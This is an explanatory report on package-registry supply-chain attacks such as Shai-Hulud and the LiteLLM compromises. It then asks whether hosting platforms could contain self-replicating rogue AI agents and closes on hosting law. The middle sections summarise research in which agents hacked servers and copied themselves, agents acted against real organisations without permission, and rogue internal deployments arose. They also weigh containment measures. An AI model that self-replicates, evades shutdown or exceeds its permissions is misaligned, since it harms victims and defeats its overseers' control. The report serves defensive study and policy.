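Attackers used to rely mainly on new packages with names that people might type by mistake. Larson (2026) describes in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* how they increasingly hijack packages that people already use. Registries have responded by making it harder to publish under someone else's name.

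PyPI has required two-step login for publishers since the start of 2024, so a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. If the second step is a code from a phone, attackers can still use a fake login page to steal both the password and the code. A hardware key prevents this because it works only on the website it was registered with. More than 52% of PyPI's active users have a second step that resists fake pages.

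Two-step login doesn't help if an attacker steals an access token, because a program that uses a token never logs in. Tokens can stay valid for months or years, and developers often store them in the automated systems that build their software. Trusted publishing removes the need to store one. The maintainer tells the registry which build system may publish the package. When that system has a new version ready, it proves its identity to the registry and gets a token that expires shortly afterwards, so an attacker who finds the token after that can't use it.

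PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). More than 50,000 PyPI projects now use it, a small minority given that PyPI already had almost 400,000 projects in 2022. Trusted publishing accounted for just over 20% of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025.

Trusted publishing can also produce an attestation, a signed record of where a file came from. According to Sigstore, projects using the standard GitHub tool get attestations by default, and 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 had one. In the 2023 study described earlier, only 0.21% of Hugging Face repositories had signed changes. Automatic signing probably explains much of the difference, though the study is older and counted a different kind of signature.

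### Shai-Hulud, a worm on npm

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. A worm is malware that copies itself without further help from its maker. According to Semgrep's *Security Advisory* (2025), it worked like this:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and a script in it ran automatically.
2. The script searched the computer for passwords and tokens and tested which ones worked.
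3. It copied them to a public GitHub repository named "Shai-Hulud", where anyone could read them.
4. If it found an npm token, it added itself to other packages that the token's owner maintained and published them as new versions.

One of the first infected packages people noticed was tinycolor, which had more than 2 million downloads a week. StepSecurity credits the discovery to a user, franky47, who reported it on GitHub. Semgrep's log records the first suspicious posts on social media at 11:11 a.m. California time on 15 September, and the security company Socket published a technical analysis about five hours later. GitHub says it learned of the attack on 14 September, so it may have been warned privately before the posts appeared.

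Outsiders found the worm and worked out how it spread, but only npm could stop it. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. This worked because every newly infected package had to be uploaded to npm. In this case, npm met all four conditions for a chokepoint.

The block didn't stop new versions of the worm. Semgrep had already listed seven different hashes for the malicious script, and on 24 November a rewritten worm, Shai-Hulud 2.0, infected more than 500 packages. Datadog Security Labs noted that the new worm could spread without instructions from an outside server, so shutting one down wouldn't have stopped it. Chehab reports in *Root Cause Analysis* that infected versions of 17 packages from the software company Postman were available for about six hours.

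The first infected packages appeared at 04:11 UTC, and the last one Datadog saw appeared at 18:00. An engineer at the software company Trigger.dev installed an infected package at about 20:27. The worm had apparently stopped spreading by then, but at least one infected package was still available to install.

GitHub has since made attacks like Shai-Hulud harder. GitHub (2026) describes a version of npm's installer that doesn't, by default, run the scripts the worm depended on. Since May 2026, maintainers have also been able to hold each new version until someone approves it with a two-step login, which a worm with a stolen token can't complete. That month a related attack, "Mini Shai-Hulud", still hit more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, according to LiteLLM.

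### LiteLLM, compromised twice

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets software use AI models from many companies through the same interface. Users install it 15 to 20 million times a week. In March 2026, attackers got hold of a PyPI token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. They uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. The second contained a file that ran whenever Python started, collected passwords and keys, and sent them to the attackers.

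Outsiders discovered the attack because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plugin in the engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM without being asked. Willison (2026) recounts that the engineer investigated with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, which confirmed the malicious file in an isolated test and suggested contacting PyPI's security address. FutureSearch also saw hundreds of bots flood the public discussion of the attack, which made the warning harder to find.

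PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the first report of the malicious LiteLLM versions came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. Thirteen people reported the package. By the time of the quarantine, the malicious versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but that can't be right if the first report took nearly twice as long.

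If PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM at the first report, it would have prevented about 57,000 of those downloads, assuming a steady rate. But automatic quarantine isn't always that quick. PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx, another package attackers hijacked in the same campaign, 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, presumably because it took that long for enough trusted people to report it.

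The quarantine stopped new downloads, and LiteLLM released a clean version six days after the attack. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were safe because it pinned every package to a known version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations took whichever version was newest. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a summary written by AI, says the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations.

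LiteLLM then adopted trusted publishing and rebuilt its release system, but attackers compromised it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the key from the public file but forgot to cancel it. An attacker used the key to reach a tool that held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, then stole two engineers' tokens as well.

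The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release system and point it at malicious code. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had tokens for two of them. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malware, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid.

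LiteLLM's staff noticed the malicious upload after a little over an hour, and the package was available on PyPI for 1 hour 43 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon credentials.

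### Whether registries have become faster

Early studies found that malicious packages stayed up for months. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) reports that packages were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) describes 339 newly discovered malicious packages. A fifth of them had been up for more than 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads each.

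Comparing those numbers with LiteLLM's two and a half hours would be misleading, because most of the older packages were obscure and few people would have noticed them. A fairer comparison is event-stream, an npm package with nearly 2 million weekly downloads that an attacker took over in 2018. Nobody noticed the malicious code for almost two months. Registries and researchers seem to have become much faster at catching malware in popular packages. But event-stream's malware quietly targeted Bitcoin wallets, and a similarly quiet attack might still last for weeks.

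Some evidence also suggests that PyPI's defences are deterring attackers. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, down from 1,575 the year before. But npm accounted for 90% of the malware ReversingLabs found in 2025, so attackers may simply have moved there. Larson's count is less encouraging, with more than 2,800 malware reports to PyPI in roughly the year to May 2026, though several people may have reported the same package.

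Even a quick response is too slow for a package that people install hundreds of times a minute. PyPI therefore recommends a "cooldown", in which a developer's installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, has done this by default since July 2026, except for security fixes. A three-day cooldown would have avoided the two malicious LiteLLM releases and the infected Postman packages.

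A cooldown only works if someone finds the malware during those three days. FutureSearch found the malware in LiteLLM because a computer installed it within hours and crashed. If everybody waited, only the researchers and scanners that examine new uploads could find malware, and they might miss some that people would have noticed by accident. That doesn't seem like a reason to skip the cooldown, since some people will always install new versions early and researchers can inspect a package without installing it.

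### What carries over to models

The table shows how the main defences would apply to three of the problems on model repositories.

| Defence | Malicious file | Backdoor in the weights | Uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reports and quick quarantine | Useful, since a reviewer can confirm the attack | Useful once someone has found the trigger | Little use, since the dispute is about policy |
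| Short-lived upload tokens | Prevent some hijacks, but don't stop a dishonest uploader | The same | No use, since the uploader is open about it |
| Cooldown | Useful if researchers check new uploads | Little use unless someone tests the model within days | No use |
| Removal | Protects later users | Leaves existing copies in use | Leaves existing copies in use |

Removal works better for packages than for models because build systems keep downloading from the registry. Once PyPI had blocked the malicious versions and LiteLLM had released a clean one, ordinary updates delivered the clean one. A company that has copied a model to its own servers may never contact Hugging Face again. Some software checks for a new version whenever it loads a model, so its users would automatically get a correction, but also a hijacker's version. Pinning a version would protect them from the hijacker's, as it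 protected some of LiteLLM's customers.

If someone hijacks an account and replaces a model's weights, the platform can restore the old ones. But if the original developer planted a backdoor, there may be no clean version to release, because every version may contain it and nobody can yet remove backdoors reliably.

In one respect, a late warning is more useful for a model than for a package. LiteLLM's malware stole passwords as soon as it ran, so people who heard about it the next day could only change their passwords. A backdoor in a model may stay inactive for months until something triggers it. A company that downloaded a model in March and learns in June that it has a backdoor may still have time to stop using it before that happens. Model repositories therefore have a stronger reason than PyPI to warn earlier downloaders.

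Package reviewers also have a somewhat easier decision to make than model reviewers. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* describes the same overlap between harmless and malicious code that makes pickles hard to scan. But once someone has shown that a package sends passwords to a stranger, hardly anyone will defend it. People may agree on what an uncensored model does and still disagree about whether the platform should host it. Automatic quarantine would be risky for such models, because a few trusted reporters could take down any model they disapproved of. A platform could limit automatic quarantine to malicious code and to backdoors that a second person has reproduced.

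PyPI's check for lookalike names would be harder to copy. It flags new projects whose names are suspiciously close to existing ones, and a similar check might have caught the fake privacy filter. But people who compress or retrain a model normally keep its name, so a check on names alone would flag thousands of honest derivatives. Flagging only new accounts that copy both a model's name and its description would be more practical.

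Model hosting platforms could easily copy how GitHub handles leaked tokens. Anyone who finds a GitHub token in public can submit it to GitHub, even without knowing whose it is, and GitHub will cancel it. If Hugging Face had offered a service like this, the first researcher to come across the leaked tokens that agents found before July's break-in could have cancelled them all.

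## Could platforms stop a model or agent that is running out of control?

npm could block the Shai-Hulud worm because every newly infected package had to go back through npm. An AI agent that is copying itself has to go back to a hosting platform only if it needs something there, such as a rented model or a rented computer. Platforms could therefore probably stop an agent that depends on their machines, provided someone recognises it in time, but they could do little about copies running elsewhere.

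### Where the model is running

Many agents use a model rented from an inference platform. The agent's program runs on someone's computer and sends each prompt to the platform, and the model's reply determines its next action. If the platform suspends the account, the agent can't choose another action, though any programs it has already started will keep running. The developer of a closed model can cut off every agent that uses it, because the weights stay on the developer's machines and those of a few partners. Many companies may host the same open-weight model, and each controls only its own service.

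An agent can also run on copied weights, using computers that the agent or the person behind it has rented. No inference platform is involved, so stopping the agent falls to the cloud provider, which can shut the machines down in minutes. But the provider has to know which machines the agent is using, and it ordinarily can't see which model a customer is running. It would have to rely on payment records, the amount of data moving in and out, or a report from a victim.

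Finally, the copies may be on machines that no cooperating platform controls, such as a home computer, a hacked company's servers, or those of a cloud provider that ignores requests. The owner of a hacked machine will usually agree to switch it off once someone explains the problem. If the owner is running the agent on purpose, stopping it will probably take a court order or the police.

One agent could be in all three situations at once. It might use a rented model for its hardest decisions while copies of a smaller model do routine work on other machines.

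### Can current models copy themselves?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to complete the whole process in the real world.

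RepliBench scores each skill separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a server, find login details, and install a working copy of a model along with the program that turns it into an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered prompts.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one specialised chip, also reached 33%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate to about 72% for Opus 4.6, 27% for Qwen3.6-27B and 15% for GPT-5.4.

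The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed a larger Qwen model that the researchers had supplied. The smaller Qwen model copied itself, and in one demonstration it did so repeatedly. Starting from a single prompt, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine.

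That demonstration shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The larger Qwen model managed the first step in 19% of runs, the second in 9% and the third in 6%, again leaving out refusals. If the steps were independent and the agent had one try at each, about one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three.

The test was also easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Few servers reachable from the internet have chips suited to running these models, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle. But the models in both studies are several releases old, so current ones would probably do better.

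As of December 2025, AISI hadn't seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously, according to Air and colleagues. In a study by Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues, described in Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of 32 models copied themselves, but only after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", which come close to telling a model to do so.

But agents have gone well beyond their instructions in other ways. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with something other people's software depends on.

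An agent may be able to escape control without leaving its developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. The AI company would be hosting such a deployment itself, so outside platforms would see nothing until the agents reached them, as OpenAI's did in July.

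Developers' own rules may not prevent the release of models that can self-replicate. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped self-replication from the abilities that trigger one of its stronger sets of safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

### Emergency measures

The table compares the steps platforms could take. The speeds are rough estimates of how long each step takes once someone has decided on it, and exclude the time needed to notice the problem.

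| Measure | Speed | Who else it could harm | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Minutes | The customer, who may be a victim | The platform's terms of service |
| Cancel a token | Minutes | Programs that use the token legitimately | The company that issued it |
| Stop a hosted model for everyone | Minutes | Every customer who relies on the model | The platform's terms, and probably senior managers |
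| Block further downloads | Minutes | People installing or reinstalling the model | The repository's terms |
| Warn people who have the files | Hours to days | Few people, unless the warning is wrong | Permission to use download records this way |
| Check customers' identity | Must be in place beforehand | People who need anonymity or lack documents | Company policy or law |
| Share alerts with other companies | Minutes to hours, if they have agreed how | Customers whom an alert wrongly implicates | An agreement, and a legal basis for sharing personal data |

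Suspending an account is usually the least drastic way to cut off a rented model or shut down rented machines. But the agent may be using a stolen key. If the key belongs to a hospital, for example, suspending the account would also cut off the hospital's staff, so cancelling the key and issuing a new one would do less damage. The cloud provider should pause rented machines and keep their contents, because deleting them would destroy the evidence of where the agent had been.

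Cancelling tokens also limits what an agent can do to other organisations, but only the company that issued a token can cancel it. If an agent has collected tokens from ten companies, all ten must cancel theirs.

Stopping a model for everyone makes sense if agents are appearing under new accounts faster than staff can suspend them, or if the model is misbehaving for ordinary customers too. This could be very disruptive, since businesses may have built the model into customer service or medical software. Temporarily limiting each account's requests would be less disruptive, and would slow a busy agent more than most human users.

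Blocking downloads would have affected only a minority of the successful runs in the experiment by Air and colleagues. In most, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it was on. In a smaller number, it worked out that the same model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, though nobody had suggested this. A block would also break legitimate software that downloads the model each time it starts.

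Warnings are better suited to a flawed model than to a spreading agent. Partnership on AI says that hosting services enforce their rules through logins, which gives them more influence over uploaders than downloaders. A repository may be able to warn downloaders who logged in, but if an agent broke into a company's server, the repository couldn't reach that company, because it never downloaded the model. The server's cloud provider is more likely to know whom to contact.

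Several of these measures take only minutes, so much of the delay would come from deciding whether to use them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. A platform could set its own threshold in advance and decide who can act. For example, it might let the engineer on duty suspend any account for an hour, but require two senior managers to approve stopping a model for everyone. That stop might end after six hours unless the managers renewed it.

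### Identity checks

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and cloud companies and inference platforms could do the same. Identity checks might keep some agents from renting computers, and would help investigators connect accounts that belong to one person.

The RepliBench results are a reason for caution about identity checks. AISI includes these checks among its tasks, and getting computing power is one of the things models do best. A check designed to stop careless human fraudsters may not stop an agent for long. Checks that rely on someone having met the customer in person should work better, but they cost more and exclude more people.

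Deciding whom to check is also difficult. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A cloud company that checked only customers renting hundreds of chips would miss an agent using this model, but checking everyone who rents one chip would burden many students and hobbyists. Identity checks therefore seem most useful for keeping agents away from the largest models, which need many chips at once.

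Identity checks can't stop an agent from breaking into a machine that someone else has rented, but they do ensure that the cloud company knows who rented it and can warn them.

### Sharing alerts

Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare records to identify July's attackers, and companies would probably have to do the same for any agent that uses several platforms. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to establish who was responsible, because that would affect how other countries responded.

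For alerts to help in an emergency, each company needs someone on call who can act on them. The companies also need to agree on how certain a finding must be before they pass it on. An unconfirmed alert might justify pausing a machine for an hour, so that the model or agent running on it can't make more copies of itself while someone investigates.

Useful alerts also depend on somebody noticing the agent. Air and colleagues list several signs of an agent copying itself, including very large file transfers, unusual chip use, new model servers and network scans. But people who work with AI move huge files and start new model servers every day. A cloud company that reacted to any one of these signs would interrupt many ordinary customers, so it would do better to look for several together.

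### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running, and 80% of them are on cooperating platforms. The platforms recognise half of those, and stop 90% of the ones they recognise before they can move or copy themselves again. The share they stop is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

so 360 copies stop and 640 survive. If the survivors double every day, the time they need to get back to 1,000 is

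log₂(1,000 / 640) ≈ 0.64 days, or about 15 hours.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They are still useful for comparing the factors. The table shows what would happen if the platforms made one factor perfect and left the others unchanged. The last column assumes that the platforms repeat the operation every day and that the percentages stay the same.

| Change | Copies stopped at once | Time to make good the loss | Daily change in the number of copies |
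|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15 hours | Up 28% |
| Every copy is on a cooperating platform | 45% | 21 hours | Up 10% |
| Platforms recognise every copy they host | 72% | 44 hours | Down 44% |
| Platforms stop every copy they recognise | 40% | 18 hours | Up 20% |

Recognition matters most here because it has the most room to improve. It is also the only one of the three that could turn growth into decline by itself, which would happen once platforms recognised about 70% of the copies they host.

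Over a longer period, the share of copies on cooperating platforms limits how much those platforms can do. Even if they stopped every copy they hosted, the 200 copies elsewhere would grow to 1,000 in about 56 hours. The last column doesn't show this because it assumes that 80% of copies are always on cooperating platforms. In practice that share would probably fall, since the copies elsewhere would be the ones that survived.

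Slowing the agent's copying would also help. If the copies doubled every two days instead of every day, they would need about 31 hours to recover from the first operation. Repeating the operation daily, and removing 36% of the copies each time, would then shrink their number by nearly 10% a day. Identity checks and blocked downloads could therefore be worthwhile even if they only delay new copies.

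The number of copies might double faster or slower than once a day. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, but the researchers had provided easy targets. They contrast this with a 2024 estimate that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled daily, one copy would become 1,024 in that time.

### Would a capable agent avoid the platforms?

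There is a good case that platforms would be decisive early on. The most capable models are closed, so an agent that relies on one stops working when the developer cuts off access. The AISI and METR findings suggest that, at least until early 2026, agents were better at getting started than at making themselves hard to remove. Acting early also helps because shutting down the only machine an agent is using prevents every later copy, while shutting down one of 10,000 has little effect.

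Sceptics argue that an agent capable enough to be a serious threat could also avoid companies likely to shut it down. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Air and colleagues think that once an agent has left its original machines and begun copying itself, there is no single off switch. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of July's attack, calls relying only on better security for test environments a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants common rules for every company.

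Both views could be right about different agents. An agent that avoided every cooperating platform would have to run on whatever computers it could find elsewhere, probably with a smaller, less capable model. How much protection this gives depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, platforms may have only about half a year between the first closed model that can survive as a rogue agent and an open-weight model that can do the same.

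The remaining options would be much worse. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three that the United States might attempt alone against an AI that had spread around the world:

- **Exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics.** Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, the power grid might fail, and other countries could mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack.
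- **Shutting down the internet.** The servers at the root of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses have 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail about a day after those servers stopped, but a capable AI might not need website names.
- **Releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers.** Such programs are speculative and could themselves get out of control.

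Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that preventing the situation is far more important. If it is known which data centres are running the copies, he thinks cutting their power would be better than a nuclear pulse. Cloud companies' records might be one of the few ways to find out where the copies are running.

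## What does the law require of hosting platforms, and should it require more?

Platforms can take most emergency measures against a dangerous model under their own terms of service, but the law rarely requires them to. In the EU and the US, a host's main duties begin when someone complains about illegal material. Neither jurisdiction requires hosts to test models before publishing them. American politicians and companies spent much of 2026 arguing about Chinese open-weight models, but by late November the US government hadn't imposed any new duties on the companies that host them.

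### Notices and monitoring in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers services that store material for their users, which includes model repositories. A host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out.

Anyone can send the host an electronic notice that gives the exact address of the material and explains why it is illegal. The host is treated as knowing about the illegal material from the notice only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that removes something must normally give the uploader its reasons. All but small platforms must also give the uploader at least six months to complain free of charge, and must let the uploader take the dispute to a certified outside body. This is presumably why Hugging Face's policy mentions such a body.

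These notices are suited to malicious files and backdoors with a known trigger, as are reports to a package registry. They do little about uncensored language models, because no EU-wide law forbids altering a model so that it stops refusing requests.

The Act also forbids EU countries to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity, though narrower orders are possible. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove identical copies of a post that a court had already found illegal. By the same reasoning, courts could probably order a platform to block exact copies of one illegal model, but a duty to search every upload for backdoors would probably require new EU legislation. Platforms that scan voluntarily don't lose their protection for doing so.

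The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which is normally the organisation that develops a model and releases it under its own name. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the model's provider. DeepSeek therefore has duties for its models, and Hugging Face doesn't take on those duties by hosting the files.

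Under the EU's AI Act, developers of most open-weight models need only a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce serious risks, even if the weights are open. They don't need the European Commission's approval before release. A repository has no duty to ask whether the developer assessed and reduced the risks, although it could easily refuse to publish a very large model until it had seen the assessment.

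### Immunity and its exceptions in the US

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a blackmailer uses an uncensored model from a repository, Section 230 will probably defeat a victim's lawsuit against the repository. It also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so users usually have little legal recourse when a platform deletes their models.

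Section 230's protection is less certain for an inference platform. The law doesn't cover information that a service helped to create, and an inference platform runs the model that generates the answer. A court could decide that the answer came only from the customer's prompt and the developer's weights, or that the platform also helped to create it.

Section 230 doesn't apply to federal criminal law or to copyright. The law doesn't require a host to follow the copyright procedure described earlier, but a host that ignores a notice loses its protection and may have to pay damages if the material infringes someone's copyright. To keep its protection, a host must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, but it doesn't have to search for infringing material.

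The Take It Down Act of 2025 is stricter. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' material have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours after the person in it reports that it was published without consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers realistic AI-generated images as well as photographs, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

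Under the Act, a woman shown in a fake nude can demand its removal within two days, including when a model's page displays it as a sample. The Act probably doesn't cover the model itself, because a file of weights is not an image, so the add-on that made the picture may stay up and be used to make more. The Act also gives uploaders no right to a counter-notice and protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, so a cautious platform will tend to remove whatever people report.

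### British law on models made for child abuse images

In February 2025 the British government proposed a criminal offence aimed at AI models in its Crime and Policing Bill. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program or electronic file made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, and carries up to five years in prison. Hosts aren't liable under the bill if they didn't know what they were storing and remove it promptly when they find out.

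Whether the law covers a model depends largely on the words "made or adapted". An add-on trained on abuse images clearly fits, while a general image generator doesn't, even if some people misuse it. An image generator with all its safeguards removed is harder to classify, because whoever removed them may have wanted to make legal pornography or abuse images.

Testing whether a suspicious model can produce illegal images is also a legal problem, because a successful test creates one. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. Without similar authorisation, a platform required to test models this way would risk committing a crime.

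Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already requires services where users share material to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The Act defines content to include "data of any description", which seems broad enough to cover model weights. In July 2025 Civitai said it couldn't afford to comply and blocked UK visitors from the whole site, including its harmless models.

### Content, product or tool

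Suppose someone uploads an add-on that makes sexual images of a particular actress. If the law treats the add-on as content, the actress can complain about it as she would about a picture. If the law treats it as a product, she might seek compensation for harm caused by its design. If it is only a tool, responsibility may fall mainly on whoever uses it to make an image. Gorwa and Veale argued in 2024 that platforms hosting models were in "a sort of regulatory vacuum".

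European courts have since disagreed about whether a model contains the works used to train it. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights didn't store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, which they could reproduce from simple prompts. These were first-instance decisions about different models, so they don't settle the question for repositories. If higher courts took the Munich view, a copyright owner could send a repository a notice about the weights themselves.

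The EU is moving towards treating AI as a product. A directive that applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 counts software as a product, so people can claim for certain kinds of harm without proving that the maker was careless. It excludes information itself and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive may well not cover a hobbyist's free model, but it may cover a company that builds the same model into a paid service. It isn't clear whether a file of model weights alone counts as software or information.

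In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide. The case later settled, and it concerned a finished app, so it gives little indication of how courts would treat model repositories.

In the United States, some software is protected speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code qualifies because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's billions of weights the way programmers read source code, but researchers do publish and study them. If courts decided that publishing weights was speech, a law requiring government approval before publication would be much harder to defend than one requiring platforms to remove something a court had found illegal.

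### The American dispute over Chinese models

The Chinese company Moonshot introduced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to Just Security, the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. American officials accused the company of training Kimi on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice called distillation. Moonshot denied it.

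Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. This account comes from one unnamed source. Officials who wanted less regulation stopped the order, along with other proposed restrictions.

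An order like that could have amounted to a ban for smaller hosts. No available test can prove that a large model has no backdoor, so nobody could honestly guarantee its security. A big cloud company might accept the risk and charge customers for it, but a small inference platform could go bankrupt after one successful claim.

As talk of restrictions returned, more than 270 organisations, including Hugging Face, Google, Nvidia, Together AI and DigitalOcean, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules. OpenAI also signed, although two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that the company and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. These positions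 can be consistent, because the signatories also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

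The table shows what had become of the main American proposals by late November 2026.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Considered in 2025 and dropped |
| Government review of powerful models before release | Voluntary, with no restrictions on open models after release |
| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion |
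| Keep Chinese models out of federal contract work | Recommended by two House committees |
| Restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | In force since 19 November |

Under Trump's voluntary AI framework, companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework's text was still unpublished in October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so outsiders couldn't tell exactly which models it covered.

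*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) describes a proposal to require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they used a Chinese model. This would affect the companies that use the models more than the platforms that host them, though some customers might switch models to avoid the publicity. Reuters also found that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

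Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report comparing Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion helping carriers replace. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove than that equipment because people can rename them and build them into other products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for where models come from. These could give repositories a reason to improve their ancestry records, but the recommendations aren't binding.

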